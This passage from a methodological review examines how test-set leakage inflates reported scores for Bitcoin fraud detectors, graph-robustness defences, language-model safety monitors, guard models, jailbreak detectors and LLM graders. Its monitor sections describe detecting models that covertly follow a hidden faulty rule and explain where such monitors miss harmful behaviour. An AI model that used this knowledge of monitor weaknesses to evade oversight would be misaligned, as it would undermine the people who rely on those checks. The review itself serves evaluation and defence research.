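Elliptic did not publish the definitions of its features. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, worked out the definitions of 151 of the 166 by matching the dataset to the public Bitcoin ledger. Weber and colleagues had described 94 of the features as local information about a transaction, but only 21 of those concern the transaction by itself. The rest summarise the histories of the Bitcoin addresses that sent or received the money, such as the total amount received, the number of transactions and the time between first and last use.

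Elliptic computed all these histories at a single point, block 575,059 of the ledger. The test period ends at block 487,975, so at about ten minutes per block, the histories include about 20 months of activity after the last test transaction. If an address joined a scam during the training period and kept receiving money until the end of the test period, the features of its first transaction already include everything it would later receive, which a detector screening live payments could not know.

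The features also let a detector recognise addresses. An address has the same history in every transaction, in both the training and test periods, and Elliptic labels a transaction by who controls the addresses that send the money. A detector can therefore learn that a particular set of numbers belongs to a criminal and spot those numbers later, without learning anything about how criminals behave. Splitting one attacker's messages between the tuning half and the test half creates the same problem. Elliptic also normalised the features over the whole dataset, which is a smaller leak.

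Deleting the test transactions before training does not block these routes, so Maganti's inductive scores, including the forest's 0.821, still depend on information from the future. Šafář and colleagues did not measure how much this inflates the scores. They propose computing each address's history as of the time of the transaction and keeping any address that appears in training out of the test set. Elliptic's licence forbids publishing a modified dataset, so they released a tool for building a new one.

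### Separating the split from the features

Elliptic++, an extension of the dataset, labels addresses instead of transactions. Each address appears only once, so none can be in both the training and test sets. But the standard split divides addresses by their position in the file, not by date, and the features cover each address's whole recorded activity. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, corrected these problems one after the other.

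They first recomputed the 55 features from the public ledger. Each feature matched the published value for at least 99.9% of the 265,352 labelled addresses, and a random forest scored 0.844 with the recomputed features and 0.846 with the published ones. With the definitions confirmed, they changed the split so that every test address first appeared after the training period, then cut off the training addresses' histories at the end of that period.

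| Split | Features | Random forest, F1 | Logistic regression, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position in the file | Whole history | 0.846 | 0.110 |
| By time | Whole history | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| By time | Cut off at the end of training | 0.291 | 0.285 |

The forest's score fell entirely because of the change of split. Correcting the features raised F1 by 3.4 points, about as much as the forest's score typically varied between runs. The correction could have little effect because it altered the features of only 1.45% of the training addresses. The histories in Elliptic++ cover only transactions within the dataset, and most addresses were active only briefly. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original Elliptic features, which draw on the whole ledger and extend far beyond the test period.

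Under the old split, the forest learned from addresses of the same period as the test addresses, but not from the test addresses themselves, so strictly speaking the split was not transductive. The features include the ledger blocks in which an address was first and last active, so a forest can learn that many addresses from a certain week belonged to one illicit operation and then flag others from that week. With the split by time, every test address comes from weeks absent from the training data.

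Prevalence can't explain the fall, because it was 5.4% in training and 5.3% in testing. The fixed threshold of 0.5 may have contributed. Logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, improved mainly because it flagged more addresses. Its detection rate rose from 6% to 52%, while its precision fell from 50% to 20%. Liang and colleagues report no AUROC, so the table does not show how much of the forest's fall came from ranking addresses less well and how much came from the threshold.

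Real changes in crime may also have contributed to the drop. In the original transaction data, a dark market closed during the test period, and every method that Weber and colleagues tried did badly afterwards. Even a random forest retrained after each time step, with the true labels of all earlier steps, could not reliably detect the new illicit transactions. The drop of 55.5 points on Elliptic++ therefore measures how far the old score overstates performance on a new population. The old score of 0.846 may be a fair estimate for unlabelled addresses from a period that investigators have already partly examined.

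### Robustness from a remembered graph

Researchers studying attacks on graph networks had met a purer form of the problem a few years earlier. In these attacks, someone adds or deletes edges after training to make the network misjudge certain nodes. A common defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on graphs altered by a simulated attacker. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) showed that earlier tests of this defence had a loophole, because the test nodes and their original edges were already present in training and only the attack changed between training and testing.

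Their proof takes any graph network and adds a program that stores a copy of the training graph. When someone presents an altered graph, the program discards it and runs the network on the stored copy. The predictions don't change, so the network loses no accuracy however many edges the attacker changes. In the chain of five accounts, the program would ignore a payment that an attacker added from A to E. This defence is perfect by the standards of a transductive test, but it is useless once a sixth account opens, because the stored graph doesn't contain that account.

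Nobody had deliberately built such a defence, but existing ones benefited from a similar effect. They used self-training, in which one network guesses the labels of all unlabelled nodes on the original graph and a second network trains on those guesses. The guesses for the test nodes carry information about the graph before the attack. When Gosch and colleagues separated the two techniques, most of the gain in robustness came from self-training, and adversarial training alone sometimes made the network less robust. They achieved almost perfect robustness on a standard graph of scientific papers by combining both techniques in a more flexible network. That network had learned to ignore the edges and memorised which label went with each node's features.

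They then repeated the tests inductively, adding the test nodes only after training. The table gives accuracy on Cora-ML, another graph of papers, before and after an attack that changes a number of edges equal to 25% of those at the test nodes. GCN is a standard graph network, and GPRGNN is the more flexible one.

| Network and training | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 82.5% | 38.0% |
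| GPRGNN, ordinary | 83.5% | 46.6% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial | 82.5% | 69.0% |

Adversarial training works on new nodes, but it needs a suitable network. On a third graph, CiteSeer, it raised GCN's accuracy under the same attack only from 38.0% to 43.8%, while GPRGNN with adversarial training reached 64.3%. The old protocol hid this difference because a network could appear robust by memorizing the test nodes. The inductive tests still used self-training, but the first network predicted labels for unlabelled nodes outside the test set, so those labels carried no information about the test nodes.

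A later paper, *Evolutionary Attacks on Graphs*, or *EvA* (2025), repeats the warning that transductive tests give a false sense of robustness. It presents a stronger way of choosing the edges to change. Its main experiments are inductive, and it reports transductive results in a supplement for completeness.

### Fixed graphs and growing ones

A transductive score is legitimate when the graph is complete and needs to be labeled only once. For example, investigators who have seized the records of a closed exchange could train a detector on the accounts they have identified and use it to label the rest. They can estimate its accuracy by hiding some of the known labels during training, but the estimate will be too high if the identified accounts were easier to classify than the rest.

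Šafář and colleagues apply the same rule to Elliptic, that a feature is legitimate if its value is available before the detector must classify the transaction. If classification took place on the date Elliptic computed the address histories, they would all be legitimate, but the task would be to label old transactions rather than flag new ones. Addresses that appear in both the training and test data would still inflate the score of a detector meant to find criminals who have not been identified.

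On a platform where accounts open every day, a transductive score doesn't measure how well a method handles new accounts, because the test nodes were already in the graph during training. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Uniting Heterogeneity, Inductiveness, and Efficiency for Graph Representation Learning*, give the example of new users and videos on YouTube. A method that needs every node during training has to be retrained whenever the graph changes.

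A platform could retrain its detector every night on the current graph, including that day's unlabelled accounts. A test of this system should give the detector the same access. The platform could rebuild the graph as it stood on each of many past nights, with features computed only from data available that night. For each night, it would retrain the detector, score only the accounts opened that day and compare the verdicts with labels it learned later. Training on today's graph with some labels hidden would not be equivalent, because that graph contains payments made after the verdicts. Nightly retraining is also too late to stop an account that opens in the morning and empties its victims' wallets by noon. That requires a detector that can score new nodes immediately, which should be tested inductively.

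## Language-model safety monitors fitted with and without the test inputs

Some language-model monitors judge each input as it arrives, while others learn from a whole batch. In the most direct comparison of the two, detectors that learned from the unlabelled batch ranked anomalies better, but nobody tested them on a new batch. For guard models, which label messages as safe or unsafe, a correction based on the batch average mostly made them worse. AUROC and F1 again run from 0 to 1, and a point is 0.01.

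### Models that follow a faulty rule

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer as well as they can when a question mentions one of 16 "Alice-like" characters. When a question mentions one of 16 "Bob-like" characters, the models instead follow a faulty rule that sometimes gives the right answer. In one dataset, the models judge whether a character thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. Other datasets cover arithmetic, science and the sentiment of a text. A detector has to flag the Bob-like questions using the model's internal activity. The setup imitates a model that reaches its answers in ways its supervisors don't know about.

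Every detector learned normal behaviour from a trusted set of easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions were harder and used the other twelve names of each kind. In an earlier version with only the names Alice and Bob, a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name Alice.

"Online" detectors had access only to the trusted set, so they were inductive. "Offline" detectors also had the test questions, but not labels showing which were Bob-like, so they were transductive.

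### Two measures of how unusual an input is

Mahalanobis distance, a standard online score, measures how far an input lies from the trusted average relative to the spread of the trusted data. The detector computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the trusted activations. An input with activations x has the distance √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)). Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5 in the trusted data. A question 4 units from the average on the first feature alone has a distance of 4, while a question 10 units from the average on the second alone has a distance of 2.

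The best offline detector used a version of the quantum entropy score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). It has four steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction.
2. Find the directions in which the rescaled test inputs vary most. A variance well above 1 means that the test inputs differ from each other more than the trusted ones do.
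3. Give each direction a weight proportional to exp(αλ/λ_max), where λ is the variance of the test inputs in that direction, λ_max is the largest such variance, and α is a constant.
4. Score each input by the weighted average of its squared distances from the trusted mean in these directions.

Setting α = 0 weights every direction equally and gives the same ranking as Mahalanobis distance. With a very large α, only the direction with the most variance affects the ranking.

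Suppose there are two directions, and Bob-like questions lie 3 units from the others in the second. If half the test questions are Bob-like, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3², or 3.25. With α = 4, the quantum entropy score gives the two directions weights of 0.06 and 0.94. Mahalanobis distance ranks a question 3.5 units away in the first direction as more suspicious than one 3 units away in the second. Their quantum entropy scores are 0.7 and 8.5, so that method ranks the second question far higher.

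This advantage nearly disappears when anomalies are rare. If 1% of the questions are Bob-like, the variance in the second direction is 1.09, the weights are 0.42 and 0.58, and the two questions score 5.1 and 5.2. In a real model with thousands of directions, chance variation could easily hide such a small increase. Johnston and colleagues note that anomalies are not rare in their test data, so their results may not apply to a chatbot where 1% of messages are harmful.

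### What the test questions added

The table gives average AUROC across datasets. The local outlier factor compares the density of trusted data around an input with the density around its neighbours. Attribution features estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer, while probe features estimate how much each part affects a probe trained to predict the answer.

| Detector | Access | Mistral | Llama |
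|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy, activations | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Likelihood ratio, activations | Offline | 0.828 | not reported |
| Expectation maximization, activations | Offline | 0.778 | not reported |
| Local outlier factor, activations | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor, attribution | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
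| Local outlier factor, probe | Online | 0.852 | 0.737 |

Quantum entropy had the highest average for both models, but some of these averages are not comparable. For Mistral, the attribution and probe averages cover ten datasets, while quantum entropy has results for only nine. The 0.816 average for Mahalanobis distance matches the results from a single layer on eight datasets, whereas quantum entropy combined all the layers. *MAD research update*, an earlier account of the Mistral experiments from EleutherAI, where Johnston and Belrose work, gives Mahalanobis distance an average of 0.871 when it also combines the layers. This reduces quantum entropy's lead from 12.0 points to 6.5.

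The local outlier factor on activations, an online detector, is a fairer comparison because it used the same features and the same nine datasets. Quantum entropy scored 9.0 points higher, and nearly all of the gain came from three datasets. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81 on natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another), from 0.66 to 0.98 on sentiment, and from 0.85 to 1.00 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in. On five others, the local outlier factor already scored at least 0.98.

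For Llama, quantum entropy averaged 2.9 points higher than the local outlier factor, and the whole difference came from the sentiment dataset. Without that dataset, both detectors average 0.79. The Llama averages also include two datasets on which the model failed to learn the faulty rule, although Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases. Without those two, quantum entropy averages 0.86, Mahalanobis distance 0.82, and the local outlier factor 0.81.

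Access to the test inputs did not help every method. The likelihood ratio compares how well an input fits the trusted data with how well it fits the test data, and expectation maximization refines this by repeatedly sorting the test inputs into two groups. Neither beat the main online detectors. Both were at a disadvantage because they used only a single layer, but that does not fully explain the result, because the likelihood ratio did no better than the local outlier factor when both were averaged over single layers on the nine Mistral datasets. Both had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.81 for quantum entropy.

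The gain also depended on the features. In EleutherAI's report, switching from Mahalanobis distance to quantum entropy raised AUROC by 1.2 points with one set of probe features and by 17.9 points with one set of attribution features.

No one scored these detectors on a fresh batch, so it is unclear how much of the gain is inflation. A simple test would find the high-variance directions in half of the test questions and score the other half. Some of the gain is probably real, because the method uses no labels and Bob always follows the same rule within a dataset. EleutherAI points out that having many examples of one kind of anomaly may make each easier to detect, which would not help if every anomaly were of a new kind. The brain-scan experiment described earlier did have a separate batch, and scoring the scans used in training added only 0.7 points on average. But the datasets here were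 small relative to the number of features, so each question could noticeably affect the directions used to judge it.

It is also unclear which data the Llama detectors had access to. Johnston and colleagues describe offline training as using the test questions, but EleutherAI's follow-up, *MAD research update 2*, describes it as using easy normal questions and easy Bob-like ones. If the follow-up is right, the quantum entropy detector for Llama was inductive, and its advantage came from extra examples rather than from the inputs it judged.

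Johnston and colleagues associate the offline setting with low stakes, where an operator can let some anomalies through, collect them and use them to improve the detector. They associate the online setting with high stakes, where the detector has to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs. The 0.936 therefore has little bearing on a monitor that must stop an AI agent's first harmful action. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may already be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and tests.

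### Correcting scores with the batch average

A language model used as a classifier often favours one answer because of how its instructions are worded. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) estimate this bias from unlabelled inputs. They average the model's score for each answer over a batch, then subtract that average from the answer's score on each input. In terms of probabilities, they divide each answer's probability by its average over the batch.

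For a monitor with two answers, harmful and harmless, this correction is equivalent to moving the threshold from 0.5 to the average probability of harm over the batch. Let p be the monitor's probability that a message is harmful, and p̄ the average of p over the batch. After the correction, the monitor flags the message if p/p̄ > (1 − p)/(1 − p̄), which simplifies to p > p̄. The correction does not change AUROC.

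Suppose a monitor gives harmful messages an average probability of 0.6, harmless ones an average of 0.1, and one particular message 0.2.

| | Half the batch is harmful | 1% of the batch is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Batch average, p̄ | 0.35 | 0.105 |
| Harmful, p/p̄ | 0.2/0.35 = 0.57 | 0.2/0.105 = 1.90 |
| Harmless, (1 − p)/(1 − p̄) | 0.8/0.65 = 1.23 | 0.8/0.895 = 0.89 |
| Corrected probability of harm | 0.32 | 0.68 |
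| Verdict | Not flagged | Flagged |

In the half-harmful batch, the new threshold of 0.35 is sensible because it is midway between the two group averages. In the other batch, the new threshold is almost the same as the average for harmless messages, so the monitor could flag thousands of harmless messages out of 10,000. The average can be low because the monitor leans towards "harmless" or because most of the messages are harmless, and the method doesn't distinguish between these causes.

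The correction raised average accuracy across 13 ordinary language tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model and from 75.2% to 81.1% with a large one. About ten unlabelled examples were enough for strong results, so an operator could compute the average from earlier messages instead of waiting for the batch. Zhou and colleagues gained about one more percentage point by using labelled examples to choose how much of the average to subtract.

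### Guard models given the whole test set

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied batch calibration to nine guard models, using each full test set as the batch. It measured expected calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The guard models are old, but the method depends on the batch average in the same way for newer ones. The table gives averages over seven datasets of user requests and four of model responses. Three of the guard models judge only responses.

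| Guard model | Requests, uncorrected | Requests, batch calibration | Responses, uncorrected | Responses, batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 29.1% | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 21.3% | 24.0% | 23.7% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 29.5% | 26.1% | 23.3% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 28.7% | 19.4% | 22.1% |
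| WildGuard | 14.4% | 21.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| HarmBench, Llama version | – | – | 28.0% | 27.6% |
| HarmBench, Mistral version | – | – | 17.8% | 19.0% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4% | 14.6% |

Batch calibration increased the error for all six guard models on requests and for four of the nine on responses. It wasn't the best method for any of them, even though the other two methods, contextual calibration and temperature scaling, used nothing from the test set they were correcting, with one exception described below. Contextual calibration estimates the model's bias from an empty message, and temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen with labelled data.

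Liu and colleagues suspect that the uneven mix of harmful and harmless items in the test sets caused the problem, and their results fit this. Two of the request datasets contain only harmful items, so the correction pushes their lower-scoring items towards "harmless". The error on these two rose by nearly 14 percentage points on average, compared with 0.9 points on the other five. WildGuard's error on one of them rose from 4.4% to 25.2%. On the one response dataset that is exactly half harmful, the correction reduced the error for seven of the nine guard models and left it unchanged for the other two.

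Results were also mixed on a set of jailbreak attacks, where batch calibration raised the guard models' average error on requests from 50.8% to 54.2% but lowered it on responses from 20.3% to 17.9%. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a later benchmark, uses the method outside safety monitoring, on language models that diagnose faults in computer systems. The aim is to check whether a bias towards one answer explains the models' lopsided predictions.

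The same experiment slightly inflated the measured benefit of temperature scaling on requests. Liu and colleagues chose the scaling constant on XSTest, a set of 450 labelled requests, and then included XSTest in the average for requests. The average error fell by 0.6 points over all seven datasets but rose by 0.1 points over the six not used for tuning, so the apparent gain came entirely from XSTest. On responses, where the evaluation did not include XSTest, the error fell from 21.3% to 19.8%.

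### A threshold chosen on 50 prompts

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input). The detector averages the scores of three small neural networks. On a test set of 50 synthetic prompts, its F1 was 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5. The team then tried other thresholds on the same 50 prompts, and F1 rose to 0.92 at a threshold of 0.65.

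With 50 prompts, one wrong flag changes F1 by about two points, so the 15-point gain depends on roughly ten verdicts. The team also compared several versions of the detector on these prompts, which adds to the selection bias. They also disclose that the language model they used to write the prompts may have reproduced publicly known attacks.

On 200 prompts from a public benchmark, JBB-Behaviors, F1 was 0.714. Neves and colleagues report the gap as 0.206 and warn against tuning a threshold on the final test set. But they got the 0.714 by trying many thresholds on those same 200 prompts and keeping the best one, 0.80. At the threshold chosen earlier, 0.65, F1 can't be higher than 0.714 and may be lower, so the real gap is at least 0.206.

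Even at a threshold of 0.80, the detector flagged 53% of the harmless prompts, compared with 10% in the synthetic set at 0.65. At 0.65 it would flag at least as many of these prompts as it did at 0.80. The reported rates imply that half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667, only 5 points lower than the detector's.

The choice of the final detector over an earlier single network held up better than the measured score. The final detector scored 5 points higher on both test sets, with the best threshold for each, though the single network's 0.667 on JBB-Behaviors is no better than flagging every input. The gap of at least 0.206 combines the effects of selection, leaked attacks and a change of population, which the experiment doesn't separate.

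### A limit that held only on the validation data

A threshold chosen on separate data may not give the intended error rate if the test inputs come from another population. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) presents a detector that reads a model's internal activations. For each input, it finds the most similar training examples at several layers and averages the share that are attacks across those layers. The team chose thresholds that missed as few attacks as possible while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. They then measured the false-positive rate on test inputs with those thresholds fixed.

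| Model whose activations the detector reads | Harmless texts flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi 3.5 | 0.5% | 10.7% |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

For Gemma 3, the false-alarm rate on text was 60 times the limit, which selection bias can't explain. The validation set had 14,292 harmless texts, so the limit allowed 14 false alarms. With a single fixed scoring rule, the expected rate on new texts from the same source would be about 0.105%. The team also searched 175 combinations of other settings. Even with that search, if the validation texts were independent draws, the true rate is below 1.9% with 95% confidence by the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality.

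The likely cause is that the validation and test sets contained different kinds of harmless text. Nearly all the harmless texts in the validation set were multiple-choice exam questions. The test set had 200 items from each of three other sources, and the detector flagged 11% of the general instructions, 7% of the yes/no questions and none of the hotel reviews. Azov and colleagues set the thresholds of other detectors by the same rule, and those detectors had the same problem. One flagged a third of the harmless texts, and another flagged all of them.

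Tuning more settings on the validation data sometimes made the detector worse. For Phi 3.5 on images, the team first tuned only the threshold and kept the other settings shared across models. The detector flagged none of the 460 harmless test images and missed 2.5% of the attacks. When the team tuned all the settings for Phi 3.5, the detector caught every attack but flagged 49 harmless images, and F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.96.

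An operator could reset the threshold on harmless texts like those in the test set, but 600 would be far fewer than the 2,995 needed to guarantee the 0.1% limit with 95% confidence. Sorting the unlabelled test texts by score would not help either, because 60% of them are attacks, so their overall alarm rate is a poor measure of how many harmless texts the detector flags.

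## Language-model graders tuned on the answers they grade

Guard models come already trained for their task, but many teams write instructions that turn a general-purpose language model into a grader, and they adjust those instructions by comparing its verdicts with human labels. If they then report agreement on the same labelled answers, the figure tends to be too high. Few studies report agreement on both the tuning sample and fresh answers. In two from 2026 that do, graders lost between none and more than a third of their agreement beyond chance on fresh answers. An unnoticed loss of five or ten points in accuracy can nearly double the estimated share of harmful answers.

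### How a language model becomes a grader

A grader needs a prompt that describes the task and a rubric that defines a bad answer. The prompt often includes a few graded examples, and a grader that gives scores also needs a cut-off score. To check the grader, people label a sample of answers by hand. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide for web developers, recommends 30 to 50 labelled pairs of inputs and outputs.

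Percent agreement can mislead, because a grader that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time if they judge 90% of answers harmless. Many researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen, a tool that automates much of the work of writing graders. A language model proposes criteria, such as "no personal information" for summaries of doctors' calls, and the user edits them. The model then writes several candidate graders for each criterion, some as prompts and some as ordinary code, while the user marks outputs as good or bad. The tool keeps the candidates that agree best with those marks. In one test,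 it chose graders using 16 marked outputs per task. The chosen graders caught 33% of the bad medical summaries and 73% of the bad product descriptions.

The answers being graded can influence a grader in several ways. A team may revise the prompt until the grader's scores match the labels on one sample, write the rubric after reading the answers, or convert each score into a rank or a deviation from the batch average.

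### Revising the prompt until it agrees

hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide, describes the usual loop: test the grader against an expert, refine the prompt if agreement is too low, and test again. The loop ends when agreement looks good enough, which can happen by luck. Suppose a grader agrees with experts on 80% of answers in the long run, and the team will stop once it reaches 90% on a sample of 40. A single prompt has an 8% chance of getting there. With ten equally good prompts whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets there is 55%. The real chance is lower, because all ten prompts face the same 40 answers.

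Small changes in a prompt's wording can give a team very different results to choose from. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for graders that detect made-up citations, compared four versions of a prompt on 150 references. GPT-5.1 flagged 58% of the genuine references with the default wording and 21% with a terse one. The choice of cut-off mattered much less. Picking the best one on the test data raised F1 by less than 0.35 points for seven of eight graders, because their confidence scores took only a few distinct values.

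Labelled examples in the prompt can leak answers more directly. Google's *Build an expert judge* advises developers to put a few expert-labelled samples into the prompt. If those samples also count towards the agreement figure, the prompt contains some of the right answers.

Revising a prompt without labels is not a good alternative. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 20 people revised labelling prompts with no reference labels to measure progress. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved their accuracy.

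### Agreement on fresh answers

*HALLMARK* also measures inflation more directly. The researchers used GEPA, a program in which a language model reviews a prompt's failures and rewrites the prompt, to tune a prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 200 references. They then tested the old and new prompts on 831 references that GEPA had not used. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of genuine references that the grader passes. It rose from 70.0% to 80.0% on the tuning references and from 70.2% to 76.1% on the fresh ones.

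The original prompt scored almost the same on both sets, so they were about equally hard. Tuning therefore produced a real gain of about 6 points and an apparent gain of 10. The inflation of roughly 4 points is a loose estimate, because the score on the 200 tuning references has a standard error of about 3 points. The researchers had forbidden GEPA to copy names, titles or dataset statistics into the prompt, because "prompt optimizers leak by default", but the score was still inflated. *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the program, also compares final test scores with the best validation scores, but for tasks such as question answering.

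In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) needed a grader to rate how faithfully generated sentences followed a set of facts. They labelled 540 sentences for tuning and another 108 for checking. They revised the prompt repeatedly with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the grader, then gave the final version to other models. The table shows weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

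| Grader | 540 tuning sentences | 108 fresh sentences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |

The other graders used the same prompt, and the fresh sentences were no harder for them, so the revisions had most likely fitted the prompt to DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the 540 sentences. Kochelka and colleagues also suspect overfitting. But with only 108 sentences, the 6.7-point drop in DeepSeek's rate of exact agreement has a standard error of about 5 points, so that drop alone could be chance.

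The loss can be much larger when the answers change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) simulated graders that rate customer-service conversations for bias, toxicity and personalization. In each run of 500 conversation turns, a program retuned the prompt at intervals using only past turns, so each prompt was scored on turns it had not been tuned on. After turn 214, the mix of human ratings changed abruptly.

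In one type of run, a method that rewrites the rubric made GPT-5.4-nano's average error 58% lower than with the original prompt before the change, but 12% higher right after it. With another grader, Gemma 4, a method that instead selects examples for the prompt kept its advantage at about 40%. The rewritten rubrics recovered part of their advantage after more retuning, but the experiment supplied accurate human ratings immediately, which a live service would rarely have.

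Other teams report results only on fresh answers, which is good practice but leaves the inflation unmeasured. The test samples can also be tiny. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, tuned graders at the digital bank Nubank and kept 30% of the labelled data for testing. One grader had only 90 labelled examples, so it was tested on 27 and got 24 right (88.9%). Always giving the more common answer would have got 21 right. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tuned its grader on 20 labelled examples and tested it on ten.

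### Criteria that change as people read

When people write a rubric after reading the outputs, the human labels may change along with the grader. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, mostly to check lists of people and organizations that a model had extracted from tweets. Many of them added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, or reinterpreted the ones they had. Two at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another participant, who hadn't considered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

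Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and argue that it is a normal part of evaluation. Teachers, for example, revise marking schemes as they find common errors. A company that forbids "dangerous medical advice" can't foresee every answer its chatbot will give. When it decides that a warning about maximum doses is acceptable, it settles what the rule means. Earlier labels were made under a slightly different rule, so agreement may rise after the decision because the task is clearer. Forcing people to keep their first criteria can also make labels worse. One participant twice gave an output a failing grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

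The argument justifies changing the rubric, but not measuring agreement on the answers that prompted the change. People may also adapt the criteria to whatever the model does, as the two participants did with proper nouns. If a company relaxes a safety rule because its chatbot often breaks it, the measured rate of harm falls even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

Rubrics can also become too specific. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system that writes rubrics automatically, tried adding criteria based on how a model's answers differed from one expert's answer. The new criteria tended to turn the expert's incidental choices into requirements, which could penalize other correct answers.

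A team can revise its grading rules freely without inflating measured reliability if it stops revising before the final test. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends testing the written labelling rules on small pilot samples until clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements, and only then labelling the full collection. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) uses one labelled set to find faults in the rules and a separate set, which never influences the revisions, to score each revision. A chatbot company can apply this approach by finalizing its rubric before people use it to grade fresh answers.

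Some criteria depend on the batch even after their wording is final. One practitioner in the EvalGen study wanted to plot the lengths of a batch of answers and look for unusual ones. A grader that flags answers that are longer than the rest will miss a chatbot that rambles in every answer. Ranking scores within the batch, or subtracting the batch average as in batch calibration, has the same weakness.

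### Correcting the flagged share

Suppose a grader flags 14% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers as harmful. Some of the flags are wrong, and the grader misses some harmful answers, so the true share may be higher or lower. Let θ be the true share, d the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and a the alarm rate. Flags come either from harmful answers that the grader catches or from harmless ones that it flags by mistake, so

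a = θd + (1 − θ)f.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (a − f)/(d − f).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders, using the medical terms sensitivity for d and specificity for 1 − f.

If the company takes these values from the sample on which it tuned the grader, the correction can be badly wrong.

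| | Values from the tuning sample | Values from a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Correction | (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) | (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) |
| Estimated true share | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| Share of flags that are right | 68% | 33% |

The company would think the chatbot gives about 1,060 harmful answers when it gives about 570. It would also believe two thirds of its flags are right, when only one third are.

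The error comes mainly from the specificity. The estimate is 12.0% with the tuning value for specificity and the fresh value for sensitivity, but 5.0%, close to the truth, with the reverse combination. A small error in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate by (1 − θ)/(d − f) times its size, while a small error in the detection rate shifts it by only θ/(d − f) times its size. When harm is rare, the company should therefore devote most of its labelling effort to harmless answers.

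*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction becomes less reliable when d − f, known as Youden's J, is small. If J is 0.3, overlooking five points of false positives can shift the estimate by almost 17 points. J can also depend on which model wrote the answers. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when grading Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, applying the same error rates to both produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. A company that replaces the model behind its chatbot should therefore measure the grader's error rates again.

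### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the flagged share without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. The grader scores the whole batch, and people label a random subset. The grader's average error is the share of the subset it flags minus the share people find harmful. Subtracting this error from the share flagged in the whole batch gives the estimate.

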